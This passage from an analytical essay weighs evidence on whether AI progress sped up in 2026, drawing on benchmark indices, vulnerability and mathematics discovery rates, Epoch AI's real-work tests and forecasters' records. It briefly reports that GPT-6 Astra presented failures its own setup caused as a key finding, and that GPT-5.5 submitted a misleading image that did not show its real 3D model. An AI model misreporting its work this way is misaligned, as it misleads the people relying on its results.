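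OpenAI may provide a useful comparison sooner. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If models this good speed up research, OpenAI's trend should steepen. But Astra leads because of mathematics. On software engineering alone, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's internal index also gives more weight to coding and agent tasks, which are probably more useful for AI research. A comparison of the two companies' trends should therefore use the same tasks for both.

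Data on past models and training runs would help more than waiting, which will do little to show whether an apparent acceleration came from a method scaled up late or from a baseline that only looked slow. If Anthropic re-ran its 2024 models on today's benchmarks, the results would show whether low recorded scores had made earlier progress look slow. The dates and sizes of its reinforcement learning runs would show whether it scaled up that method late. Anthropic could publish both without describing how the method works, although the size of the runs might interest competitors.

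### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

If AI is getting better at useful work, people should be making more discoveries with it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, tests this with public records from three fields. It looks for a change in slope around January 2026, whether or not anyone credits AI with the discoveries. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain despite their checks.

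Reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, have risen sharply.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

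The extra reports aren't all trivial. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the number rated above low severity rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. But AI's role is uncertain in cases like Microsoft's, where few reports credit it. People may also have searched harder because they feared AI-assisted attacks. One security firm found that the number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six months, while the number disclosed rose by 45%.

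METR finds that mathematics has likely accelerated, but that the acceleration is hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a large online archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures, and that errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022.

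Lists of open problems measure importance better, but few of the problems on them get solved. Mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. Between a revision of the list in December 2025 and mid-August 2026, people and AI resolved two more and half of another. At the old rate, the chance of three or more results in that time would be a little over 10%. METR's data end before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, so they probably understate the acceleration in mathematics over 2026 as a whole.

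METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms up to early August. It studied seven series, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of a commercial optimisation program and the fastest times in a contest to train a small language model. AI contributed to two of the seven. In one, an AI system cut the 2.59-second record for training an image classifier by about 23%, but earlier contestants had made gains as large. These results puzzled Cunningham and Rush because researchers had reported that even simple AI methods could beat the best known results on several optimisation problems.

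Finding better algorithms resembles AI research more closely than finding software flaws does, so this result counts somewhat against compounding acceleration. But AI companies have good reasons to hide their best algorithms. Google DeepMind disclosed in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. A company could make dozens of such improvements without any appearing in a public contest. METR also suggests that people may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities than for better algorithms, that AI may suit some fields better than others, and that some fields may have worse data.

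The vulnerability data don't fit the strict claim that AI has improved only on benchmarks, but they fit well with the weaker claim that it has improved mainly where success is easy to verify. Running an exploit shows whether it works, and other people or software can check a proof.

### Tests on ordinary research work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that is harder to grade. The tasks came from five kinds of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could comfortably hand the task over to AI. In October 2026, the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

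One of Astra's errors shows why that wasn't good enough. In a pilot experiment, it limited the models it was testing to too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An inexperienced reader could easily have believed this, and a researcher would have had to redo part of the experiment.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. The index evidently misses much of what made Claude Fable 5.2 more useful to Epoch AI.

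If the October and November tests are comparable, Anthropic's best result rose from 65% to 82% while OpenAI's didn't change. That gain would be hard to explain if Anthropic's models had improved only on benchmarks. But two tests of a small research organisation's work can't establish a trend, and they measure how good models are, not whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score will understate progress.

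A model can also improve rapidly while still failing every task. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements. A model with a 65% chance of meeting each one would complete the task only about 1% of the time. At 82% it would succeed about 14% of the time, and at 95%, about 60% of the time. Staff might therefore see little benefit for years and then hand over much of their work within a few months.

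AI's results on paid freelance work show a similar combination of low reliability and fast improvement. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which human judges consider AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rapid rise since then, with Claude Fable 5 in the lead, though the newer models also had better software. Human judges are still necessary to catch misleading submissions. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture that didn't show its actual 3D model, which was crude and misshapen.

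### Forecasters' records

Readers who can't judge the evidence themselves may want to trust whoever has forecast AI progress best. Greenblatt and Cotra are good test cases because they made numerical forecasts and later discussed their mistakes.

Anthropic had predicted that AI matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave this only about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025. He proposed to count the prediction as false if, by July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, most remote scientific work at a company or most remote office jobs. He also worked out that, if Anthropic was right, AI should first make research engineers about five times faster by September 2026 and almost fully automate their work by December.

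The evidence on those milestones is now mixed. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speed-up in October, but METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

The table compares some forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Not met, in Greenblatt's judgement | Too fast |
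| Greenblatt, from METR's trend: three-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Three hours and six minutes by May | Too slow |
| Greenblatt: speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | About 1.7 from AI, on METR's figures | Probably too slow |
| Cotra: 24-hour horizon at 50% success by the end of 2026 | She raised it to over 100 hours within two months | Too slow, in her view |
| *METR Time Horizons*: AI roughly doubles the speed of companies' research in early 2028 | About 1.7 at Anthropic in October 2026, on METR's figures | Probably too slow |

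Several of these results are less clear than they look. Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3, which Mowshowitz reports, would be correct if AI's true multiple is about 1.2, the low end of METR's range. METR changed its time-horizon test in January, which may explain part of the error in the second row. Cotra's original range was also wide, with a 20% chance of a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40 hours.

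Some forecasts have also been too fast. In May 2026, eight months after Amodei's deadline, Anthropic put AI's share of its own merged code at more than 80%. Greenblatt thought in late 2025 that progress was somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but the scenario's writers now put Anthropic five months ahead of it. A reader would therefore have judged the scenario too fast in late 2025 and too slow now. METR also quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that 2026 would end with at least a million proven conjectures and solved problems. If AI proved 1,000 in August, the monthly number would have to grow more than fivefold every month for the total to reach a million by then.

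A few outcomes can't show who is skilled, because good forecasters often miss and poor ones get lucky. Over three unrelated forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster has a 49% chance of seeing at least one result above their 80th percentile. If 100 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right, and those are the records others will notice.

If the 2027 prediction fails, that will be surprisingly weak evidence about whose judgement was better. Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. If the powerful AI doesn't arrive, the result favours Greenblatt's judgement by a ratio of only 1.9 (94% to 50%). If it does arrive, the result favours Anthropic's by 8.3 (50% to 6%).

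The forecasts in the table that were too slow also share a cause, since most of them underestimated how fast models would improve in 2026. These errors are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones. They justify somewhat faster forecasts from people who used the same trends, but they don't show that the fastest forecasts are right. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and her estimate could have been reasonable even if that doesn't happen.

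Forecasters' explanations of their errors are more useful. In the spring, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 and now expected it to be faster. He had also thought that AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long. Readers can see that he most underestimated AI where results are easy to check, and can adjust his other forecasts accordingly.

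### Deciding before the answer is known

Some decisions depend on which explanation of Anthropic's speed-up is right. For example, a foundation might have to choose between a four-year and a one-year programme of AI safety research. Suppose the four-year programme would produce 100 units of useful work if progress stayed near its present pace, but only 10 if acceleration compounded and made most of its questions obsolete. The one-year programme would produce 50 in either case. The four-year programme is then better unless the chance that acceleration compounds is above about 56%.

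The foundation therefore needs to judge only whether the chance is above or below 56%. If it can't tell, it could fund one year with an option to extend. By the end of that year, a compounding pace and a constant one should be about 11 points apart on Anthropic's index.

Other decisions are the same under all four explanations. A hospital can decide whether to install security updates faster without knowing why Anthropic's scores rose, because researchers are already reporting vulnerabilities in common software at several times last year's rate, and attackers can read those reports too.
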